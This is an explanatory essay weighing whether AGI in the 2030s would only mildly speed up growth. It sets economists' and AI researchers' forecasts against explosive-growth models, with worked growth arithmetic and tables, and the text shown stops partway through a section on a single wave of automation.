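# Would AGI in the 2030s Only Mildly Speed Up Economic and Technological Change?

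## The question, and what counts as mild acceleration

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how it would affect economic growth. Real income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Some expect AGI to sustain that rate, as earlier inventions did, or perhaps raise it somewhat. Others expect growth to be several times faster, possibly ten times, because investors could add machine workers as fast as they could pay for them, which they can't do with people.

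The question is whether growth would stay near its usual pace or become many times faster if AGI arrived in the 2030s. When AGI will arrive is a separate question, and people combine answers to the two in every way. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, told the interviewer Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AGI would blend into the usual 2% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) concluded that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly speed up growth tenfold. Yet Besiroglu did not move his expected date closer between 2023 and 2025, unlike most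 of the forecasters in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*

The date from which change is measured also matters. Moll and Imas make claims only up to around 2041, not about 2080 or 2100. That period would include about six years after AGI if it arrived in 2035, and about two if it arrived in 2039. They could be entirely right about growth up to 2041 without settling whether AGI in the 2030s would only mildly speed up economic and technological change.

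In late 2026, forecasts of when AGI will arrive span more than twenty years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert said 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said 2028 or 2029 in an October interview covered in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The previous December, he had said five to ten years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi recounts that others moved their forecasts earlier in November, after the evaluator METR reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the past 18 months, which is some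 reason to favour the earlier dates.

### Three machines with one name

Zvi writes of these dates that "different people are talking about different things", and the same is true of growth. People use the term AGI for at least three different kinds of machine.

One meaning of AGI is a software agent that carries out tasks of many steps while a person checks the results. Karpathy likens the agents he expects to interns. In a call centre, he would look for AI to handle 80% of the volume, with people taking the rest and supervising the AIs in teams of about five. Some executives use the word AGI for systems that already exist. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* mentions such claims from Nvidia and OpenAI, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called premature.

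Another definition of AGI is a machine that does all the work people do at a computer. Most dated forecasts are about something like this, but their definitions differ in ways that matter for growth. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. FutureSearch asked when machines could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and cheaper than people. An employer has little reason to pay five times the wage for the same work unless speed or quality makes up the difference. The Institute's panel could therefore agree that AGI exists some years before it is cheap enough to noticeably raise national output.

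Legg further divides the mental side into minimal and full AGI, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes. Minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories. He expects full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. That gap matters for a growth forecast because a machine that can only do office work adds to output directly, whereas one that can also do original science might raise the pace of invention.

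The most demanding definition of AGI is a machine that, together with robots, can do all work, including physical work. Karpathy says this was the original idea at OpenAI, where AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. He calls leaving out physical work "a pretty major concession." He guesses, while saying he doesn't know the numbers, that pure knowledge work that could be done from home makes up 10% to 20% of the economy. That is still a few trillion dollars a year in the United States. But if his guess is roughly right, at least four-fifths of economic activity would be beyond the direct reach of an AGI confined to computers.

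Part of the disagreement over growth comes from these differences. Erdil and Besiroglu predict a tenfold acceleration from AI that substitutes *broadly* for human labour. A reader who pictures AI as a supervised intern can reject that figure without disputing any step of their argument, and Erdil and Besiroglu could accept that reader's forecast for intern-like AI. But Moll and Imas grant the technologists their explosion in capabilities and still arrive at baseline growth of 4% to 5%, so people who agree about what AI can do still disagree about the economics. It is best to use "AGI" only for the second kind of AI, which does nearly all intellectual work, and to state each time whether robots come with it.

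### What growth measures

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. It includes a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought, since the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Rising prices increase GDP in dollars, so statisticians remove inflation to get real GDP. Real growth is the yearly change in real GDP. Real GDP divided by the population is a rough measure of real income per person, which economists use to compare living standards over time.

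Forecasters use different measures of growth. Moll and Imas have bet that US real GDP *per person* will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, wrote about gross world product, the total output of all countries. World output normally grows a little faster than income per person in the richest countries, because it also reflects population growth and catch-up growth, the rapid rise of poorer countries as they adopt technology that richer ones already have. Double-digit growth has happened many times, as Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, but in countries that were catching up. AGI would have to speed up the leading economies, which have nobody ahead of them to copy, so the measure to watch is frontier growth, the yearly growth of real income per person in those economies.

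Growth can come from more inputs or from better use of them. Total factor productivity, the usual measure of technical progress in economic data, is output per combined unit of labour and capital (capital being machines, buildings, software and the like). Economists calculate its growth as a remainder. In rich countries about a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two-thirds to workers, and the standard method uses those shares as weights:

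growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − ⅓ × growth of capital − ⅔ × growth of labour

Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for 0.67, and the other 1.33 points are total factor productivity. A boom in data centres can therefore raise GDP by adding capital, without any measured technical progress.

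Forecasts of productivity and GDP are not interchangeable either. When productivity rises, investment becomes more profitable, so firms add capital, which raises output further. With the shares above, a lasting extra percentage point of productivity growth eventually adds about 1.5 points to growth in output per worker. This rule works reasonably well for the past because the shares have been fairly steady. It is less reliable with AGI, since the share of income that goes to workers might change.

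Finally, per cent and percentage points are easy to confuse. In September 2026 Elon Musk guessed that AI would roughly double US growth in the following year, from 2% to 4%, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. That would raise the growth rate by 100 per cent, or two percentage points. If he had said that AI would raise growth "by 2 per cent", this would literally have meant an increase from 2% to 2.04%.

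### How fast is fast?

Small differences in yearly growth compound into very large differences in income, which are hard to judge by intuition. The time income takes to double is a better guide.

| Growth per year | Income doubles in | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 | The usual pace at the frontier |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 | Upper end of mild acceleration |
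| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 | Double-digit growth begins |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 | Double-digit growth |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | Explosive growth begins |

Mild acceleration means frontier growth that rises above 2% a year but stays at or below about 5%. Double-digit growth means 10% or more. Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at 30%. He applied it to world output, which has recently grown at about 3% a year, so reaching it would mean a tenfold increase in the growth rate. Growth between 5% and 10% has no settled name and would not fit either school's prediction very well.

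"Mild" here means only mild compared with the other forecasts. Davidson counted a rise to 4% annual growth as one version of what he called the standard story, in which the twenty-first century goes on much like the twentieth. Moll and Imas call 4% to 5% "massive". Both descriptions are fair. At 5%, a country becomes twice as rich in about 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

Moll and Imas recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that implies. Doubling income in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year. A tenfold increase requires 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are now. Moll and Imas bet that most people who start from the level of income would arrive at much lower growth rates than people who start from the rate, which seems likely. This method can catch careless numbers,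 but it provides no evidence about AGI, because how hard a hundredfold rise is to picture has little bearing on whether it could happen.

They also point out that growth would hardly jump to its new rate overnight. If income is to double in 15 years but grows at the ordinary 2% for the first five, it must grow about 6.1% a year for the remaining ten. A tenfold rise with the same slow start would require nearly 25% a year. An average over a long period can thus conceal much faster growth near the end, and a forecaster who expects AGI in the mid-2030s should expect most of any acceleration to come in the later years.

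### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose AGI makes the economy 50% more productive, once, with no further gains. This is a level effect, meaning that output ends up permanently higher but growth then returns to its old rate. How much measured growth rises in the meantime depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology. The gain adds about 4 percentage points a year if it is spread over ten years, and about 1.4 if it is spread over thirty.

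Including ordinary growth of 2% a year, the quick version gives growth of roughly 6% a year for a decade, and the slow version gives about 3.4% a year for three decades. The same invention, with the same eventual value, therefore exceeds the range of mild acceleration in the first case and is well within it in the second.

A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate, and it can look much less impressive at first. If AGI permanently raised growth from 2% to 3%, the economy would need about 42 years to get as far ahead of its old path as the single 50% gain would put it. Its lead would then keep growing past 50%.

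An economist five years into a boom of 6% growth could not tell from the growth figures alone whether firms were working through a fixed stock of improvements that would run out, or whether each round of improvement was helping to bring about the next, for instance by speeding up research or paying for more machines to do research. She would have to look at what was producing the gains.

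## The case that AGI would continue ordinary progress

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away and that the economy would keep growing at about 2% a year after it arrived. The second claim is more surprising, but the first got most of the attention. Fortune (2025) reported "shockwaves through the tech world" over his view that the industry was moving more slowly than its hype suggested. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi quotes a later post in which Karpathy stood by his dates, calling them five to ten times more pessimistic than the ones at San Francisco AI parties but still optimistic next to those of AI sceptics.

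### AI as more computing

Karpathy regards AI as an extension of computing, and computing as a late stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, automated part of programming decades ago. Search engines and better code editors then helped engineers work faster and build better tools, and language models now help engineers build the next language models. On this view, AI that improves AI is "business as usual," because people have been using their tools to build better ones for a very long time.

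He had expected AI to show up in GDP, so he also looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in the growth figures, and couldn't find them. The first iPhone had no App Store and few of the features now associated with smartphones. Those features arrived and spread gradually, so the figures never jumped, and he expects the same of AI.

AI could be contributing a lot to growth even if growth stays at 2%. Older sources of growth run out, since a country can electrify its factories only once. If growth would have fallen to 1% without AI, then AI that kept it at 2% would be supplying half of all growth. Patel asked Karpathy whether he meant that AI would keep the economy growing at 2%, as the internet had, and Karpathy said yes. His view is hard to test because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without AI.

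He slightly overstates the point about computers. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) says broadband raised US growth by roughly a percentage point in the late 1990s, to about 5% a year. That gain was visible, but it didn't last, and one point for a few years is much closer to mild acceleration than to anything the other school predicts. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), a reply to a forecast of growth above 20% within ten years, makes a similar case from an earlier and larger upheaval. In the fifty years after about 1870, people got electricity, a consumer society and fast travel, yet the post's author knew of no extreme GDP or productivity figures from that period.

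Karpathy's other reason for expecting gradual change is that AI becomes useful for some kinds of work before others. When he and Patel spoke, businesses paid AI developers mostly for coding, apart from ordinary chat. He attributes this to code being text, which is what language models learn from, and to programmers already having software that shows exactly what an edit changed. Slides have no such software, so someone has to build it before an AI can usefully edit a presentation. If every kind of office work has similar obstacles, AGI would reach them at different times over a period of years.

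Much of Karpathy's caution comes from self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in a demonstration in 1986. In about 2014, a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the product was close. In 2025 he still didn't consider the problem solved. He explains the slow progress as a "march of nines." A system reaches its first nine when it works 90% of the time, its second at 99% and its third at 99.9%, and each nine takes about as much work as the last. Tesla got through perhaps two or three in his five years.

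The nines matter most in jobs with many steps. If a job has 20 steps, and a mistake at any of them goes uncaught and ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 12% of such jobs correctly. At 99% it completes 82%, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. The march of nines is therefore a good reason to expect AI to arrive late, but a weaker reason to expect it to arrive gradually, because a single extra nine takes this AI from nearly useless to quite useful. Differences between jobs would make the change more gradual. Some jobs need two nines and some need six, so machines would take them over at different times.

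Karpathy was describing the agents of October 2025, which he said couldn't remember what people told them and were poor at using a computer. If Moll and Imas are right that capabilities have since begun to explode, AGI will come sooner than he thought. An earlier arrival wouldn't by itself refute his view of growth, which rests mostly on how technologies spread.

### Labour, or one more tool

Patel replied that AGI differs from every earlier technology because it is "labor itself." A spreadsheet makes an accountant more productive, but an AI that can replace a person at a computer amounts to another accountant, and there could be billions of them. Patel expects AGIs to find work without a national plan, as talented immigrants do when they take jobs or start companies. He pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had many capable people and relatively little capital, and grew by more than 10%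 a year for decades.

Karpathy answered that computers were labour too. ("Computer" was originally a job title for people who did calculations.) They took over a vast amount of information processing that clerks had once done, and growth continued as before. He said self-driving cars are also computers doing labour, and they haven't changed the trend either.

The comparison with computers works up to a point. When machines took over arithmetic, the clerks and their successors moved to work that machines couldn't do, much of it intellectual. AGI would by definition do nearly all of that intellectual work too. Growth would then depend on how much other work is left and how much it slows everything else. The history of computing can't settle this, because computers never came close to taking over most intellectual work.

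Self-driving is poor evidence because it has been too small to show up in GDP, whatever its eventual effect. Zvi estimates that Americans make around 2 billion car trips a week, and Waymo was providing about 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, or about one trip in 8,000.

Patel's examples also have a weakness, because much of the growth in Hong Kong and Shenzhen was catch-up growth, which isn't available to the richest economies. The Industrial Revolution is a better precedent for him. By his figures, growth rose from about 0.2% a year to about 2% without any one crucial invention, so a tenfold change in growth doesn't require the sudden jump that Karpathy finds implausible. Karpathy said he was a little suspicious of the records from before that time and had no strong opinion. This leaves a large gap in his case, because he extrapolates a trend of two or three centuries but has no settled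 view of the one time the trend changed. He did say he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another" about whether AGI is different.

### Does the view deny its own premise?

When Patel pressed him, Karpathy objected to what he called the assumption of "God in a box," that people will suddenly have a fully general, flexible artificial human they can set to work on any problem. He expects AI to do some things and fail at others, and society to absorb it gradually.

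Zvi accuses Karpathy of denying the premise. Patel had asked what would happen once true AGI existed, and Karpathy more or less answered that nothing of the kind would suddenly appear. Zvi also finds Karpathy's position inconsistent. Karpathy says growth will stay at 2%, but he also says that society is on an exponential that will become "extremely vertical," that life will feel very foreign, and that people will probably lose their understanding of events and then their control over them.

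The first charge mostly holds. Karpathy keeps OpenAI's original definition of AGI, which covers every economically valuable task, but his reasoning about growth assumes that machines will keep failing at many of those tasks. His forecast is therefore about the years before AGI, or about AGI only in the weak sense of a supervised intern. Zvi points out that a gradual transition ends up in the same place as a sudden one, so if AGI would raise growth to 20%, slow adoption would delay that by some years but not prevent it.

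The second charge is weaker, because a strange world and an ordinary growth rate can go together. Someone who fell asleep in 1870 and woke in 1920 would have found plenty that was foreign. Growth could also stay at 2% without any law of nature holding it there, if AI can reach only a small part of the economy. The two men disagree about how large that part is. Karpathy guessed that work a person could do entirely from home is 10% to 20% of the economy, while Zvi thinks that knowledge work is closer to 75% of economic value. Zvi started with an estimate from Claude Sonnet, a language model, that 30% to 35% of work is purely knowledge work and 12% to 17% is purely manual. He counted half of the mixed remainder as knowledge work, which brings the total to about 60% of work, and got to 75% of value by assuming that knowledge work is worth twice as much as the rest.

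These figures measure different things, and neither is a careful estimate. A doctor can't do her whole job from home, so Karpathy would leave her out, whereas Zvi would count the hours she spends on diagnosis and paperwork. Zvi's definition seems better for AGI, which could take over those hours without taking over the whole job.

A rough calculation shows how much growth depends on the share of the economy AI can reach. Zvi supposes that for a while AI would supply about 60% of the value in the work it can reach, with people doing the harder remainder. The calculation also assumes that the AI costs almost nothing and, generously, that the people whose time it saves are just as productive in the remaining work. If AI can reach 15% of the economy, the middle of Karpathy's range, it takes over 9% of all work and output rises once, by about 10%. Spread over thirty years, that adds 0.3 percentage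 points a year to growth, which would be very hard to see in the data. If AI can reach 75%, Zvi's figure, it takes over 45% of all work and output rises by 82%. That adds about 2 points a year over thirty years, or 4 points over fifteen.

Karpathy is nearly right on the first set of numbers and clearly wrong on the second. But even on the second set, growth would peak at about 6% and fall back once the gain was complete. Reaching 20% would require AI to speed up invention, or investors to keep adding machine workers long after they had replaced the human ones, and this calculation includes neither.

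### Slow sectors and normal technology

The economist Tyler Cowen expects slightly more growth than Karpathy does. He estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point to growth each year. Few people would notice that from one year to the next, but after thirty years incomes would be about 16% higher than without it. He expects the effect to be this small partly because government, health care, education and non-profit organisations, which together make up something like half of the US economy, change slowly and seldom go out of business for failing to change. He also argues that as intelligence becomes cheap, other constraints, many of them human, will limit growth.

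The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument at a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026, according to the Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*. He argued that sectors such as consumer electronics and media adopt new technology quickly, and their prices fall. In slower sectors such as health care, education and housing, governments restrict supply or subsidise demand, and prices stay high however good the technology gets. He expects the economic impact of AI to disappoint both "utopians and the doomers." The Cato Institute remarks that this forecast rules out the extremes but leaves open most of what lies between them.

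Unlike Karpathy's, this argument applies to AGI proper, because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, no AI can sign it. The slow sectors would also become a bigger drag on growth, because they would make up a growing share of spending as everything else became cheaper. The argument's weak point is that governments can change these rules. The more capable AI becomes, the more a country gives up by keeping it out of hospitals, particularly if neighbouring countries allow it. Half a point a year is a reasonable guess if the rules hardly change for decades, but growth could be much faster if they do change.

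Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave this family of views its best-known name in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects. They treat inventing a method, building products on it, and adopting those products as separate steps. Adoption requires people and organisations to rearrange their work around the products, and they expect it to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that AI will ever be far better than people at tasks such as forecasting, where much of the difficulty comes from chance and cannot be removed by thinking harder.

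The essay argued both that AI will spread slowly and that it won't greatly exceed human abilities, and a reader can accept the first claim without the second. Their November 2026 restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, relies more on the first claim. The three call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They still expect people and institutions to set the pace of change.

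They still have some doubt about capability, since they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, AI would fall short of AGI in much of ordinary office work. But in 2025 Zvi described a normal technology as what the world would get if progress stalled soon, and that doesn't fit the newer version, which expects no stall.

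### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas concede more to the technologists than anyone else on this side. They accept the explosion in capabilities, and they say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10%. They show this with a version of the Solow model, an undergraduate staple in which capital and labour produce output and people save part of that output to build more capital. Ordinarily, adding capital brings diminishing returns. If capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26%. Once machines can do the workers' jobs, investment enlarges the workforce too, so diminishing returns no longer hold growth back. Moll and Imas find that growth can then explode even with seemingly innocuous numbers in the model.

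What they doubt is that the real economy would behave like the model. Double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years, they argue, would require all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. Spending stays high on the things that machines have taken over. It doesn't drift towards messy jobs, goods that people want from other people, scarce physical inputs, or anything else that machines can't produce from start to finish.
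3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively, because AI automates research and development.

The second condition is the least obvious. When a machine makes something very cheap, people may buy more of it and still spend less on it in total. Their money then goes to whatever is still scarce, which comes to make up most of GDP. In another of Patel's interviews, Imas gave the relational sector as an example of what stays scarce, meaning goods and services that are worth more because a human was involved. If a machine became a thousand times better at something that had shrunk to 1% of spending, that would barely raise growth.

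On the third condition, Imas asks in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* who would buy the output if automation shifted most income away from workers. Firms that expected weak demand might stop investing, and the economy could shrink even as its capacity to produce grew. This could happen, but only if the owners of capital neither spent nor invested the income that used to go to workers, and governments didn't tax and redistribute it.

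These conditions also help to answer Patel's comparison with immigrants. Moll and Imas say that AI is different from adding a million workers to the economy. Unlike an AGI confined to computers, a million immigrants would spend their wages and could do physical work, so they could work in any sector, including those short of people.

The five conditions are far from independent, because an AI good enough to automate research would also greatly help automate everything else. If each had a 60% chance, the chance of all five holding would therefore be higher than the 8% that independence implies. All five may not be necessary, either. By Moll and Imas's own account, the explosion in the Solow model comes from capital replacing labour, so sufficiently thorough automation might produce very fast growth for a while even if technology improved at an ordinary pace. A single large cyberattack would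 be terrible, but it would reduce the level of output rather than the long-run growth rate, and growth could resume afterwards. The first two conditions seem to matter most.

An economy could also meet a condition only partly. Automation of most sectors, but not all, might produce growth of, say, 7%, which is neither double-digit nor mild. Moll and Imas describe the uncertainty around their 4% to 5% as enormous and say they aren't making a forecast. Their baseline is slightly below the middle of three scenarios from the AI developer Anthropic, which the Bennett School of Public Policy gives as 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. Moll's bet is safer than the article's claim because *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the threshold at 15%. He would win the bet if growth were 12%, even though that would refute the article.

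Moll and Imas also suggest that AI insiders expect so much mainly because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy, and that motivated reasoning and the elegance of growth theory may play a part. They are probably partly right, since a programmer whose own work has sped up tenfold can easily forget about hospitals and building sites. But economists can make the same mistake, because their data come largely from a period in which only people could do most intellectual work, and AGI would change that.

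A related position is that AGI could greatly speed up technological change without doing the same for the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion that speeds up science and technology, but doubts that GDP will explode too. It argues that keeping a frontier economy growing at even 3% a year is already very hard, and that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce thirty times as much. On this view, a flood of discoveries in the 2030s would be expected and would be weak evidence about economic growth. The resource argument is weaker than it looks, though, because faster science could lead to ways of producing more from different resources.

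## The case that automating intellectual work would transform the economy

People who expect AGI to transform the economy usually start with labour. Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines and buildings, such as trucks and power stations, are accumulable, but human labour in rich countries isn't, because people there don't have more children as they get richer. AGI would make labour accumulable, since people could spend part of each year's output on chips and robots that do the work of additional people, then use what those produce to buy still more.

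In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons why AI automation could make economic growth about ten times faster. The AI workforce could expand very quickly. It would include researchers, whose discoveries make everyone more productive. And if AI automated most of the economy in a short time, output could rise enormously even if growth then returned to its old rate. They assume AI can also do physical work, so their argument would only partly apply to an AGI confined to computers, unless capable robots soon followed.

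### Machines that build machines

Diminishing returns ordinarily stop growth that comes from investment alone. Suppose a country with a fixed number of workers invests 20% of its output each year, and 5% of its capital wears out annually. Its capital grows faster than its output. Once the capital is worth four years' output, all of the investment goes to replacing what wears out, and growth stops unless technology improves.

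Full automation removes this limit, as in Moll and Imas's version of the Solow model, because doubling the machines then doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory that they revised in 2025, reduce the matter to how many machines a machine can build in a year. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, writes the growth rate of such an economy as:

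growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Output per unit of capital is the amount that a dollar's worth of machines, chips and buildings produces in a year, and small changes in it matter a great deal.

| Share of output invested | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.33 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 20% | $0.50 | 5% | 5% |
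| 20% | $1.00 | 5% | 15% |
| 25% | $0.92 | 5% | 18% |
| 56% | $0.50 | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | $1.75 | 5% | 30% |

A fully automated economy that produced 33 cents a year per dollar of capital would grow more slowly than the United States has since 1870. The American economy now produces about 40 cents per dollar with 165 million workers, if its capital is worth $70 trillion, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume. Full automation would therefore lead to explosive growth only if the machines were also cheap for what they produce, or if the country invested much more than it does now.

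The 56% in the table comes from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which households invest that much because returns are so high. Latham-Proença uses the model's 18% growth as a benchmark, not a forecast. The most important number in the argument is how much a dollar of automated capital would produce once that capital includes the mines, factories and power systems that reproduce it. Latham-Proença guesses this number and admits to having no credible estimate of it.

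Investment may rise. If machines did nearly all the work, their owners would receive nearly all the additional income, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital save more of it than people who live on wages. The same shift of income led Imas to ask who would buy the output. If the owners invest the money in more machines, growth speeds up.

Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate what an AI worker would cost. They start from an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 prices, they calculate, hardware that could do the same would cost about $15,000 per worker. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than

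$150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

When a country invests 20% of its output, this limit is almost exactly $15,000. At that price a dollar of capital produces about $1.50 a year.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. It treats depreciation as negligible, yet the $15,000 figure assumes that a chip is in use for only three years. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if 30% of capital wore out each year, the country would have to invest 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. If it invested only 20%, it wouldn't grow at all. Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain is ten times as large, which would cut the yearly output of a dollar of capital from $1.50 to about 30 cents. The calculation also leaves out robots. Industrial welding systems cost about $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed a robot at that price, a dollar of capital would produce about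 36 cents a year, slightly less than it does today.

Other considerations support the cost argument. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, fast enough to offset a tenfold higher cost in a little over eight years. Software might also come to need less computation than a brain does, and a company can copy its best AI worker, unlike its best human employee. On balance, the cost argument shows that very fast growth is possible with plausible numbers, though equally plausible numbers give almost no growth. The argument gets stronger the later AGI arrives, because hardware will have had more time to get cheaper.

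Trammell and Korinek point out that if wages keep rising, they will eventually exceed the cost of any machine that can do the same job, even if the machines don't get cheaper. But that gives little reason to expect this in the 2030s, because wages that grow by 2% a year take 35 years to double.

Natural resources such as land are an exception because they can't be manufactured, but Trammell and Korinek point out that they receive less than 5% of income. With today's income shares, productivity growth of 1% a year supports growth of about 1.5% a year in output per worker. If machines earned 95% of income and resources 5%, the same productivity growth would support output growth of 20% a year. This calculation assumes that the resource share stays at 5%. If resources were essential and everything else became abundant, their owners would collect a rising share of income and growth would eventually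 slow, but Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration first.

They also describe a case in which machines can build machines, but people are still needed to make what consumers buy. If capital grew by 15% a year and had a one-third weight in producing consumer goods and services, consumption would grow by 5% a year. Factories and data centres could therefore multiply rapidly while living standards rose only mildly faster than before.

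### More output, more researchers, more ideas

So far, growth has been fast but steady. For the growth rate to keep rising, technology has to improve as the economy expands, and the economist Paul Romer's work on ideas helps explain how it could. Only one factory can use a particular machine at a time, but any number of factories can use the same solar panel design. Davidson imagines duplicating every factory and every worker. Output would double without new ideas, because both sets of factories could use the old ones. If the larger workforce also came up with new ideas, output would more than double, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

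How much more depends on the idea production function, an equation that relates new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already found. A common version is:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology improves when more researchers work on it. It is usually below one, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments can't start until others finish. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy as a whole. With that value, a country that doubles its research effort can eventually support technology that is only about 25% more productive.

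Research by humans has produced steady growth at best. The number of researchers has risen exponentially over the past 80 years, but income per person has kept growing at its usual rate. AI researchers would change this because a richer economy could build more of them. In the table's example of an economy growing by 15% a year, doubling the number of machines and AI researchers makes technology about 25% better, so a dollar of capital produces $1.25 instead of $1 and growth rises to 20%. Growth reaches 26% after a second doubling and 34% after a third. The three doublings take about four years, three years and a little over two years. These figures assume that research yields results as fast as the economy grows, which is generous.

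With the 0.32 estimate, the loop would still accelerate growth if some scarce input kept output from doubling when machines and AI workers doubled, as long as output rose by more than about 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore consider this evidence moderately strong, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

Taken literally, the equations imply infinite output on a particular date, which can't happen. Something would slow the loop before then, but the equations don't show what or when. They are more useful for judging whether growth would speed up than for predicting by how much.

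Davidson thinks a similar loop ran for most of history, when more food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas. It ended in about 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. On this account, growth doesn't naturally settle at the steady 2% seen since then. Davidson found that most theories could produce constant growth only if some number in them had exactly the right value. He also concluded that growth could well slow this century without AI, because population growth is slowing and the number of researchers would probably grow more slowly too. This gives some support to Karpathy's idea that AI might be needed just to keep growth at 2%. But the same theory implies much faster growth once machines can do the researchers' work, so Karpathy can't easily use it to argue that AI will only maintain the current rate.

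### Ordinary workers or a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Erdil thinks that automating a broad range of ordinary work would matter more for growth than a large supply of brilliant AI researchers. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) describes an interview in which Erdil and Besiroglu rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion but were convinced that the economy would one day double every year or two, which would be growth of about 40% to 100% a year.

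The theory gives Erdil considerable support. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. If λ/φ is one third and the population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by about 0.33% a year in the long run. Automating research but not production would raise that only to 0.5%. Progress could be much faster for a while before settling at that rate, and the long-run rate would be higher if diminishing returns set in more slowly for AI research than for human research.

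Erdil's view has two difficulties. First, AGI confined to computers can't do most physical work, so it couldn't by itself provide the broad automation he has in mind. Automating research might be how the economy gets there, and Trammell and Korinek note that it could bring forward the machines that do the remaining work. Second, Erdil and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 that explosive growth would be significantly harder if AI couldn't speed up research. Without new inventions, a larger AI workforce could only give people more of what already exists. They replied that most people could consume far more of it, since raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply GDP many times over.

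### A single wave of automation

Growth could also be very fast for a while without either feedback loop if firms automated a great deal of work in a short time. Erdil and Besiroglu give an example in which people still do 10% of tasks, machines do the rest almost without limit, and automated work can only partly substitute for human work. Output then rises a hundredfold.

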